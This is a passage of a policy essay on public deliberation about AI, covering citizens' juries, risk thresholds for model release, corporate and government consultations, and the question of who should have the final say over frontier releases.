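| Purpose | Full explanation, below human accuracy | Partial explanation, human accuracy | No explanation, above human accuracy |
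|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Assessing offenders in criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, most jurors cared more about a correct answer than about the reasons for it. Some compared a kidney match to a prize: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". But an unsuccessful job applicant could use an explanation to do better next time, and jurors doubted there was always one best person for a job. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data and the lasting effects of a wrong decision.

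Some jurors also questioned the systems themselves. One doubted that AI could judge something as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend. Another pointed out that the kidney data would come disproportionately from people who were already fairly healthy, so the system might widen health inequalities. These are good points, largely about facts, and a panel forbidden to discuss facts would have missed them.

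The choice of witnesses may explain some of the difference between the votes on the medical cases and the votes on the others. The witnesses in the medical cases included a patient waiting for a kidney and a worker who supported people after strokes. In the other cases they were people who would use the systems, such as recruiters, and nobody spoke as a job applicant or a suspect. The two juries also disagreed about recruitment. Manchester's votes split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle one, so a single jury's verdict on a close question may be partly due to chance.

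Even so, the juries judged whether an explanation is worth a loss of accuracy, which experts could not have done for them. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88 per cent of 170 physicians preferred AI that could explain itself, but nobody had asked those physicians whether they would give up any accuracy for it. The juries' findings informed guidance from Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute. That guidance advises organisations to consider the setting in which they use AI.

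Participants in newer survey experiments also favour accuracy. In one experiment from *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, participants read definitions, answered comprehension questions, and used a slider to trade accuracy against explanation for five uses of AI. Overall, people valued systems they could understand but gave priority to accurate ones.

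A panel on a frontier model would have a harder task than the British juries, because it would have to decide what to do when experts could not agree on the figures. The British jurors did not face this problem because the organisers chose the accuracy levels themselves, to give them a clear choice.

### A limit of 1 in 10,000

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that might help someone carry out a cyberattack that cuts off a region's electricity for weeks. A panel hears the arguments and decides to accept the release if it adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk of such an attack. Three experts then estimate the added risk at 1 in 1,000,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,000.

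The panel has given a precise answer, but it still does not know whether the model passes. The median, or middle estimate, is 1 in 20,000, which is comfortably within the limit. To find the mean, the panel adds the three estimates as decimals:

0.000001 + 0.00005 + 0.0005 = 0.000551

A third of this is about 0.000184, or roughly 1 in 5,400. Judged by the mean, the risk is nearly twice the limit, so the model fails.

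The mean and median differ because the most worried expert's estimate accounts for about nine-tenths of the total. If the least worried expert changed her estimate to 1 in a billion, the mean would hardly move. The median has the opposite fault, because it would stay at 1 in 20,000 even if the most worried expert put the chance of disaster at one in two.

The choice of figure depends on what the panel thinks of its experts. If it considers each of them equally likely to be right, the mean gives the overall chance of the disaster and is the figure to compare with the limit. If it suspects that one of them has made a serious mistake, the median offers some protection. A very cautious panel could require even the highest estimate to fall within the limit.

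The panel also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. If the developer does, it must withhold the model until it has answered the most worried expert's concerns or improved its safeguards. If the other two estimates stayed the same, that expert's estimate would have to fall to just under 1 in 4,000 to bring the mean within the limit. If the objectors bear the burden, the developer can release the model based on the median until someone shows that the worried expert is right. The panel should settle both matters before it sees any estimates. Otherwise, people who want a particular result can argue for the method that produces it.

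The panel could ask the experts why they disagree. One expert may assume that attackers will not get past the model's safeguards, while another assumes they will. The panel would learn more from these reasons than from an average of the experts' estimates, and testers might be able to find out which assumption is right.

Real estimates show a similar gap. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

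The choice of experts also matters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and those who knew least about them were the least concerned. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it. Either way, a panel that chose experts for their skill in building models would probably hear lower estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, which researchers informally call P(doom), than one that chose safety researchers.

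Finally, the panel must say whether its risk limit applies to each model separately or to all models combined. If each of the 23 flagship models that Segreto counted in early 2026 independently added a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, together they would add a risk of about 1 in 435 a year, even if each model met the limit on its own.

### How much risk will the public accept?

Older industries have had to set limits like these. Ziosi and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, where an annual risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. Between the two, operators must usually reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Under American aviation guidance, the worst failures, those that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely, should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

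The panel in the example would do better with two limits and a band between them than with a single limit. Even if the panel used the median of 1 in 20,000, the developer would have to keep improving its safeguards rather than treat the model as safe. The panel would still need to choose its own figures, because a disaster that harms thousands of people deserves a stricter limit than an accident that kills one.

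AI companies have mostly avoided stating such limits. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it was unclear what probability of such harm the company would accept. Almost all of the companies scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on the question. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but its thresholds still describe what a model can do and don't include a probability of harm.

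The companies have a partial excuse for not stating how much risk they accept, because nobody has good data on disasters that have not happened. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single figure can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. But a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk whether or not it states one. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals to have the public, or panels drawn from interested groups, help set limits on that risk.

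Opinion surveys suggest that many people would set low limits on the acceptable risk from AI. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians. Ninety-four per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and 80 per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Half would refuse a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe even if AI solved climate change and extended lives by 20 years.

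No single one of these answers shows how much risk respondents would accept. Noetel puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million. If nearly everyone wants that level of safety, it is odd that only half would refuse a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. Respondents seem to have judged the risk differently when the question offered them something in return, which is reasonable. They also had no chance to question witnesses or hear one another's reasons.

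The survey shows how far apart public expectations and expert forecasts may be. Noetel cites forecasters who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2 and 12 per cent. Spread evenly over the years, even 2 per cent comes to about 1 in 3,700 a year. That figure covers all AI, but it is well above the limit the imaginary panel set for one model.

Organisers also cannot learn what the public thinks from whoever turns up. Before a public event at Harvard University on the existential risk from AI, the audience answered a slightly altered version of a question that researchers had answered in 2023. The audience's mean estimate was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers'. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already, which is a good reason to choose panellists by lot and, as the organisers of the British juries tried to do, to balance their existing views.

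### What a panel may not see

Secrecy makes the panel's work even harder. Under the June 2026 White House order, agencies share results from classified cyber tests with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Developers can also give the government early access on terms that include confidentiality and nondisclosure, so officials might not be free to brief a panel.

Some of this secrecy protects the public. An account of how a model broke into a system could help an attacker do the same before anyone repairs the flaw, and detailed results on biological weapons could be more dangerous. Other secrets, such as training methods, mainly protect the company. A panel should ask which kind of secret is involved, because it has much less reason to accept commercial secrecy.

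Jurors can judge a model's release without knowing the dangerous details. If the model can break into computer systems, they need to know what kind of system it broke into, how often it succeeded and how much human help it had, but not the method it used. They need no secret information to decide how much risk they would accept or who should bear the burden of proof. Carter was also able to assess missile defence in an unclassified paper, but he could rely on well-known physics, whereas the decisive evidence about a new model may be a test result that only a few people have seen.

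One solution is to vet the panellists and let them see all the evidence, so they could notice if a summary had left something out. But security checks can take months, which makes them more practical for a standing panel than for a new jury. The checks would also exclude some people and put off others, so the panel would be less representative of the population. The members could not fully explain their verdict afterwards, and other citizens would have to take it on trust.

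A written summary is quicker, and any panel can use and quote it, but its author decides what to leave out. For instance, the chapters missing from OTA's 1988 report on missile defence dealt with enemy countermeasures, which is what readers would have wanted to know about. The public versions of Anthropic's Risk Reports pose a similar problem, since outsiders cannot tell whether a redacted passage would change the conclusion.

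The third possibility is a trusted intermediary who sees the secret evidence and answers the panel's questions about it. The external reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports do part of this job, but they are not accountable to a panel of citizens. The unsolved problems listed by Ziosi and colleagues include how to give outside assessors deep enough access without leaks and how to keep them independent. An assessor who will need the developer's cooperation again has a reason to be lenient.

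An intermediary and a public summary together look the most promising for a panel that has to report within weeks. The panel would write the questions, as a Danish lay panel does, and choose the intermediary from a list of cleared specialists whom the developer does not pay. The intermediary would answer in public where possible. If she had to withhold evidence, she would say what kind it was and whether it made the risk look higher or lower. She could also tell the panel whether she thought the full evidence put the model above the limit the panel had set. A second intermediary with the same access could say whether he agreed.

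## What has public deliberation about AI changed so far?

Most of the main public exercises on AI since 2022 dealt with how chatbots should behave once people are using them. In others, governments asked about regulation or about their own use of AI. None of these exercises asked citizens whether a developer should release a particular model, or showed them secret test results through an intermediary. The two that came closest to the question of release were a 2023 ranking of the risks that developers should test for and a 2024 US government consultation on open-weight models.

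| Exercise | People who took part | What their answers could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum on bullying in virtual reality, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 | Rules for users |
| Risk ranking with OpenAI, 2023 | 1,000 | Which risks to test for |
| Public constitution with Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 | Model behaviour |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants, 2023 | Ten teams and their participants | Model behaviour |
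| Meta's forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | At least 1,500 | Model behaviour |
| Australian consultation, 2023 | 510 submissions | Regulation |
| Colombian consultation, 2024 | 73 | A national plan for AI |
| US consultation on open weights, 2024 | 326 comments | Release |
| OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec, 2025 | About 1,000 | Model behaviour |
| Anthropic's interviews with users, 2025 | 80,508 | No particular decision |
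| Snohomish County assembly, 2026 | 29 or 40 | A county's use of AI |

### OpenAI asks how its models should behave

In May 2023 OpenAI invited teams to design and test democratic ways of setting rules for AI systems. Nearly 1,000 applied, and a committee of OpenAI staff and outside experts chose ten, which received $100,000 each. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes what the teams learned. People's views often changed, sometimes from one day to the next. Some teams found that the people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most had serious trouble reaching people with limited access to digital technology.

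The Collective Dialogues team asked Americans to agree on guidelines for AI assistants, including on vaccine information. Every guideline won the support of more than 72 per cent of Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike. But in each session, a few people thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and the majority outvoted them. A clause calling for regular updates as AI's capabilities change won 85 per cent support on average, so participants apparently expected to revisit the guidelines.

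The grants paid for prototypes. Afterwards OpenAI set up a research team, Collective Alignment, to build public input into its models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a much larger test, which surveyed people about the Model Spec, the public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English. Each read five to 20 requests on subjects where people disagree, ranked four possible answers to each request and explained the ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

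On average, the participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which the company reviewed internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were impractical.

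This is better evidence of uptake than most companies have offered, because OpenAI compared the public's preferences with an existing text and then changed the text. The 80 per cent figure is less solid, because it depends on how one of OpenAI's own models interpreted the Model Spec. The researchers also did not ask the participants whether the proposed changes reflected what they had meant. The participants never discussed anything with one another, so the exercise was closer to a detailed opinion survey than a citizens' jury.

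OpenAI also warned that it would be less likely to adopt changes to rules with more authority in the Model Spec. No user or business customer can override the rules with the most authority, which include those meant to prevent catastrophic harm. The public therefore had the most influence over default behaviour that users can often change themselves, and the least over the most dangerous uses.

The survey did not cover release decisions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec covers behaviour, while the Preparedness Framework deals with frontier risks. OpenAI has asked the public about the Model Spec, though its staff still approve the final text. The thresholds that bear on release are in the Preparedness Framework.

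Landemore, who advised the 2023 grant programme, complains that it never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. By June 2026, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each month. But a well-chosen sample of 1,000 can represent a very large population, so the narrow range of topics seems a bigger weakness than the small number of participants.

### Anthropic's public constitution

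Anthropic trains Claude partly on a constitution, a written set of principles for the model to follow. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, to find out what the public would put in one. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), four of the researchers then turned the statements and votes into a form suitable for training. They trained a model on the result.

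Anthropic found that the public's constitution shared about half its values with the one the company had written for Claude. According to Landemore, the model trained on the public's version gave less biased answers in some areas than one trained on the company's. The experiment therefore showed that a developer could use public input to train a working model, and that the input changed the model's answers.

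The project's effect on the Claude models that people use was much smaller. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it published an entirely new constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks Anthropic's staff and external reviewers. Landemore points out that the company did not consult the tens of millions of people who use Claude.

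In December 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask its users what they hoped for from AI, whether it had met those hopes, and what they feared. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that Claude also sorted the answers into categories. Anthropic probably learned a good deal about its customers from the interviews. But people were describing their hopes and experiences, not advising on a choice the company had to make, so it is hard to say what acting on their answers would have meant.

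### Meta's forums

Meta's exercises came closer to real deliberation than those of other companies. It worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has long experience of deliberative polls like the one in South Korea. In the first forum, in 2022, people in 32 countries met online in small groups to discuss harassment in Meta's virtual reality services. Two later forums covered generative AI, including what chatbots should tell users about themselves and how long companies should keep people's data.

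*Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) explains that the organisers recruit representative samples from several countries and give them briefing material. Participants then talk in small groups and question experts. Siu, the lab's associate director, counts 1,500 people from six countries in the two forums on AI, while Landemore gives more than 1,000 for each. Participants were generally open to various uses of chatbots as long as companies kept people properly informed.

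It is much less clear what Meta did with this. Siu opens her article with press reports about the company's internal guidelines for AI, which she treats as a reminder that a few people often write such rules in private. Meta had by then been running forums on AI for about two years. Kris Rose, who helped build the programme when he worked at Meta, discusses the first wave of projects in general in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026). He writes that many people saw them as "nice to have" and that they were easy to keep separate from the main decisions.

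In 2025 the Stanford lab announced a forum involving several companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, to ask the public about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Siu hoped it would contribute to industry standards in the long run. A company might find it harder to ignore a conclusion that its competitors had also heard, which would be an improvement on Meta's earlier forums. But Siu does not name OpenAI, Anthropic or Google among the companies involved, and the subject was again how products should work.

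### Ranking the risks to test for

The company exercise that came closest to a release decision was a project that the Collective Intelligence Project ran in June 2023. OpenAI was its "committed audience", meaning that it agreed to meet some of the participants and respond to the findings. The organisers wanted to know which risks the public thought researchers should measure, so that researchers could build evaluations for those risks.

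Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an exercise with 1,000 participants who matched the American population by age, gender, income and region. Over two weeks, they completed a sentence about what they most wanted to ensure so that AI would be safe for the public. A website showed them two endings at a time, and they picked the one they preferred or added their own. The final pool had 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants. The five most popular all came from participants, which is a good reason to let a panel add to its sponsor's list.

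The top-ranked statement was that people should fully understand AI systems and not rely too heavily on what they don't understand. Misuse ranked first among the specific risks, but participants gave higher priority to oversight, public understanding and good governance than to any particular danger. A statement that developers should assess models after release as well as before ranked 33rd.

Six participants then met OpenAI's representatives. One compared chatbots to satellite navigation, which had made people stop memorising routes. She feared that AI would similarly make people stop thinking critically, and said she could see herself "falling into that same trap".

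In its reply, OpenAI agreed that researchers needed to evaluate overreliance more thoroughly. It noted that the GPT-4 system card already discussed the problem and listed other projects through which outsiders could contribute. OpenAI did not name a test it would add or a result that would make it delay a model.

The thresholds in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also did not cover overreliance, the public's main concern. OpenAI may have had good reasons for this. People become dependent on a technology over months or years, so a test before release would probably miss much of the problem. If so, the participants deserved to be told that, and to be told what OpenAI would watch for after release.

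The project had another limitation that matters for release decisions. Moderators removed statements the organisers could not act on, such as the claim that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". This made sense in a project about evaluations, but it means the ranking does not show how many people would have preferred developers to withhold their models.

### What governments did with written comments

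In February 2024 the US government asked the public directly about model release, by inviting comments rather than convening a panel. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on communications policy, asked about the risks and benefits of open-weight models. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares this consultation with ones in Colombia and Australia, looking at who took part, how well governments had informed people, and whether officials used what they heard.

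The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions and gave people about five weeks to respond. Officials announced the consultation in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but did little to reach anyone else. About three-quarters of the comments came from individuals, many of them anonymous. The anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models.

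In July the agency advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict their release for the time being. This was broadly what those commenters had wanted, but it does not show that they persuaded anyone. Aaronson and Moreno found that the agency's report did not explain how the comments had influenced it. On 21 March, six days before the deadline for comments, the agency's head, Alan Davidson, had told an audience in Washington that it had "listened to concerns", without describing them.

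Colombia's science ministry allowed nine days for comments on a draft national AI plan, and at least one person had trouble finding the draft. The ministry published the final version six days after the consultation closed. It told Aaronson and Moreno that it had included relevant contributions, but they found that the final plan kept the draft's structure and content, with no changes indicated.

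The Australian government consulted on responsible AI for two months in 2023, inviting submissions and holding a virtual town hall and 11 round tables. It then published an account of what it had heard and how it planned to respond. One result was a temporary expert group that advised on guardrails for AI until September 2024.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments really changed its policies in response to the comments. This seems slightly harsh on Australia, which gave reasons and set up a new body, though it was a temporary one for experts. Their wider complaint is convincing, since officials who ask for comments can at least say which arguments they accepted and why they rejected the others. A government does not have to do what most commenters want, because commenters are a tiny and unusual part of the population and may not have heard the other side. Aaronson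 and Moreno also cite a finding that, on average across the OECD's mostly wealthy member countries, only 32 per cent of people think a government would be likely to adopt opinions from a public consultation.

### A county's rules for its own use of AI

A 2025 news story prompted the civic assembly in Snohomish County, north of Seattle. The radio station KNKX and the broadcaster Cascade PBS revealed that local officials in Washington state were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. Two county councillors then sponsored a resolution supporting an assembly, similar to a large citizens' jury, to advise on how the county should use AI.

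According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, the organisers posted 15,000 letters to random addresses and used software to select a representative group from the people who replied. The members met over three weekends in May and June 2026. Each received $500, and the organisers provided childcare.

Sources disagree about how many people took part. The National Civic League, which supported the project, gives 40, as does New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an announcement for an event about the assembly. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), by a reporter who attended, gives 29. One of the votes supports the lower figure, at least for the last day. A proposal that the county should use AI to help employees and not to replace whole departments got 79 per cent, which is possible with 29 voters (23 votes) but not with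 40.

That proposal failed because the assembly required 80 per cent support. If 29 people voted, it was one vote short. Thirty-five recommendations passed, and the final report also included several dozen others that had won more than half the votes. Among other things, the members wanted staff to disclose when they use AI to answer emails, and wanted humans to make all final decisions. They also asked for an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees to classify AI systems by risk and decide how to audit them.

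The members argued about numbers as well as principles. One group proposed that the county stop using any system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15 per cent of the time, and others wanted a limit closer to 5 per cent.

Some members wanted more time to discuss the environmental effects of data centres and complained that the facilitators kept bringing them back to what the county controls directly. A few wrote their own environmental recommendations in their spare time, and after some negotiation the organisers added these as an appendix. This was a sensible compromise, since it kept the main question narrow while letting citizens raise others.

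The other complaint was that no county employees spoke. The county executive had kept them away to protect the assembly's independence, so the members wrote rules for people they could not question. Nate Nehring, one of the sponsoring councillors, had recommended sending staff from the IT department. He was probably right, since staff could have answered questions without having any control over what the members decided.

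The assembly presented its report to the council on 8 July. Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, reported the council's recognition five days later. Councillors had told KNKX that they would consider turning the recommendations into law. In an editorial published before the assembly met, *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*, HeraldNet expected the council to say which proposals it would and would not carry out, and why. New America's announcement for its November event describes the recommendations but does not mention the council adopting any. Four months is not long for a local government that has to hold public hearings first, so it is too early to call this a failure.

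Even full adoption would not affect the release of a model, because the county is a customer and its rules apply to products already on sale. But it has legal power over its own staff, which makes it a much more promising client than a company that has asked for general opinions.

### Panels without a client

Rose also mentions the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI as a similar effort to bring public views into policy, but he does not describe their results. Other panels have had to look for an audience after they were set up. In 2023 the British campaign organisation Connected by Data recruited a small People's Panel on AI. Its members followed public events around the British government's AI Safety Summit and presented recommendations at the end. The panel had no formal part in the summit, so governments did not have to respond.

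Connected by Data is the temporary secretariat for the Citizens' Track on AI, a coalition that wants to make citizens' deliberation a regular part of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and the Global Citizens' Assembly. The coalition launched a white paper in July 2026 and later that month published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies. It is looking for a client before it gathers most of the public's views, which is a better order than the 2023 panel followed, but so far it has mainly produced plans for deliberation.

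### Influence or publicity?

Critics warned about this kind of exercise before ChatGPT appeared. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues used the term "participation-washing" for projects that make a technology look more democratic without giving participants real power. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues raised the concern that organisations may co-opt the people they invite.

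A company can overstate the public's influence on its AI without acting in bad faith. If it asks 1,000 people how a chatbot should discuss politics and follows all their advice, it may then tell legislators that the public shapes its AI. That claim would be misleading because its executives still decide alone which models to train and release.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, makes a similar objection to Claude's constitution. It argues that the more thorough a company's document is, the more it seems to settle questions that the public should still be debating. Public input could make this worse by giving the company's answers more authority. But a detailed public text also gives critics something specific to criticize, and a company that published nothing would be harder to hold to account.

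The organisers have several replies. In its call for grant proposals, OpenAI described such projects as "complements rather than substitutes" for government regulation. The Collective Intelligence Project tries to connect each of its exercises to a decision and find an organisation that will respond, which is why it asked OpenAI to commit in advance. Siu thinks deliberation gives companies insights that their own teams miss, but agrees with the critics that voluntary experiments are not enough.

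These replies are a stronger answer to the charge of bad faith than to the charge that power has not shifted. The documented changes are a new principle in Claude's constitution, some revisions to OpenAI's Model Spec and a temporary advisory group in Australia. The first two affected products used by millions of people. But the sponsors chose which suggestions to accept, and none of the changes limited what a developer could release. In a later survey by Anthropic, only 15 per cent of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

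Organisers could also say that they were still learning how to do this, a defence that was fair in 2023 but is weaker now. When Anthropic rewrote Claude's constitution in January 2026, it had known for more than two years how to train a model on principles from the public.

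## Who should have the final say over a release?

The sponsors of the AI exercises held since 2022 kept the right to reject whatever participants told them. Giving citizens more power would mean taking it from those who hold it now or denying it to others who might claim it. The main candidates for the final say over a release are the developers, an expert regulator, the executive branch of government, a citizens' assembly with real authority, and an assembly with a few defined tasks.

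They compete mainly over one of the judgements in a release decision, how much risk is acceptable.

### The companies, with evaluators inside

A developer knows its model better than anyone else and can act on that knowledge within hours. Winter and Bullock accept in *Radical Optionality* that frontier developers also have strong incentives to avoid a catastrophe, which would damage their reputations and bring regulation.

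Pledges from two companies strengthened this case in September 2026. On the 12th, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give independent evaluators continuing access to its systems, similar to an employee's. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge within hours. Unlike the external reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports, an evaluator with this access could see tests left out of the reports and notice if the company dropped one.

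The companies still define the thresholds. An evaluator can report that a model has crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds, but cannot add one for cyberattacks. Companies also disagree about how strict to be. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes Altman explaining how OpenAI differs from Anthropic on strict guardrails: "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits". That view is reasonable, and people accept cars on much the same grounds. But Altman is applying it to everyone else, and Austin points out that nobody elected him.

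Money also complicates the companies' judgement. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Amodei may be entirely sincere, but a slower race can also benefit the leading company.

One reply is to let a body that loses money when the thresholds are too loose set them. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would enforce standards and have the companies review one another's incidents. Members of a mutual share its losses, so each developer would have a reason to object to a rival's carelessness. The industry would still control the thresholds, though no single company would. An insurer also has the most reason to prevent losses that someone can claim for. Winter and Bullock count threats to national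 security and democratic stability among the harms that markets handle poorly. Few victims of those harms would have a policy to claim on.

Amodei says that AI should be "governed by legitimate democratic processes" in a reply quoted in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026). Lovely answers that no one voted for what the AI companies are trying to build. If both want democratic control, the companies can at most hold the final say until someone else is ready to take it.

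### An expert regulator

A regulator could employ people who understand the tests and do not profit from the launch. It would answer to a legislature that voters can replace. Its rules would apply to every developer in the country, so none could gain a domestic advantage by being less careful.

All this depends on whether the regulator can check that developers obey. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that it is possible to constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. If they are right, a regulator could base a licence on conditions that outsiders can check, rather than on the developer's word about safety.

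Several groups have proposed bodies of this kind. The campaign group ControlAI would create a licensing regulator with an AI Safety Board that defines the key thresholds. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's unit for evaluating AI models, should vet frontier models and stop those with unacceptably high risks. CAISI could use classified information more easily than a citizens' panel. But its $15 million budget is smaller than OTA's was in 1995, even before adjusting for inflation. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* also proposes strengthening CAISI and making it the government's main institution for frontier safety.

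Critics worry that licensing protects the companies that already have licences. In 2023, when Altman was asking Congress for a licensing agency, Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* called a licence inherently anti-competitive. The August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) partly addresses this concern. It would cover only a handful of well-resourced developers, so a small start-up would not face the same burden. The scheme would also lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

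A regulator might also be captured by the industry or by whoever holds power. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, replies that the lack of a proper agency is already a form of capture, because companies' untested claims then determine what happens to the public. He is right that the present arrangement is poor, but an agency could improve on it and still be too close to the developers.

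Expertise also cannot settle which risks are acceptable. If Congress told an agency to block "unacceptable" risks, the agency's officials would decide which risks the public must accept. Congress could instead name the harms and set the limits itself, and leave the agency to apply them. ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* records that California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws. But Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that state action is not enough for a technology so central to national security and foreign relations.

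### The executive, on security grounds

Some dangers require action before a hearing can be held. The executive has secret intelligence about foreign hackers, can act in an evening, and in the United States answers to a nationally elected president. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's order took two Anthropic models offline within hours. A regulator that had to hold hearings first could not have acted as fast.

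However, a government that can act without explaining itself may keep doing so after the emergency. In *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, criticises the administration's "voluntary" testing programme as opaque. A developer cannot comply with a standard it has not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government restricted a model because it was dangerous or because it disliked the company. Voters can punish a president for this only every four years, when they are also judging everything else the president has done.

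Defenders could reply that the law could let the executive suspend a model immediately, with the suspension ending after, say, ten days unless the government published its reasons and a regulator or court agreed to an extension. This would preserve the executive's main advantage, speed, without giving it the final say over ordinary releases.

### A global assembly and the stag hunt

Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, start with a problem that none of these bodies can solve alone. A company that slows down may lose its lead to a rival, and so may a country. The two races are connected because American companies and officials use the fear that China would win as their main argument against binding rules at home.

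Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a story they take from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. They would all rather have the stag, and they settle for hares only if they stop trusting one another. In the AI race, the stag is a pace slow enough to be safe and the hare is a temporary lead. Landemore and Tang think this comparison fits better than the prisoner's dilemma that many people describe, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does.

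A hypothetical example shows how much trust a shared slowdown requires. Suppose two developers each value a shared slowdown at 4, racing at 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone at 0. If a developer thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, so the developer should slow down only if *p* is above 75 per cent. If each puts the chance at 70 per cent, both will race, although both would prefer to slow down together. With seven developers, if a single defector removes the benefit of slowing down, each would have to believe that every one of the other six was about 95 per cent likely to keep its promise (0.95⁶ is roughly 0.74).

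Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance but do not need a world government. Assurance requires verification and a witness whom everyone believes. Evaluators with employee-like access could do some of the verifying, but the labs engage them and set the thresholds they apply, so they cannot reassure a rival lab, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose that the witness be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of labs and governments.

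The argument works only if the players prefer a shared slowdown to a lead. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 if all goes well and nothing if it ends in disaster. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at *d* then expects 5 × (1 − *d*), which is less than the 4 it would get from a shared slowdown only if *d* is above 20 per cent. A developer with a lower estimate is in a prisoner's dilemma, and assuring it that others will slow down would make matters worse, because it would learn that it could race unopposed. If it counted disaster as −20 instead of nothing, it would prefer the slowdown at any risk above 4 per cent. Landemore and Tang assume that a lead "might ruin everyone, the leader included". A witness's reassurance won't persuade a government to slow down if the government doesn't believe this.

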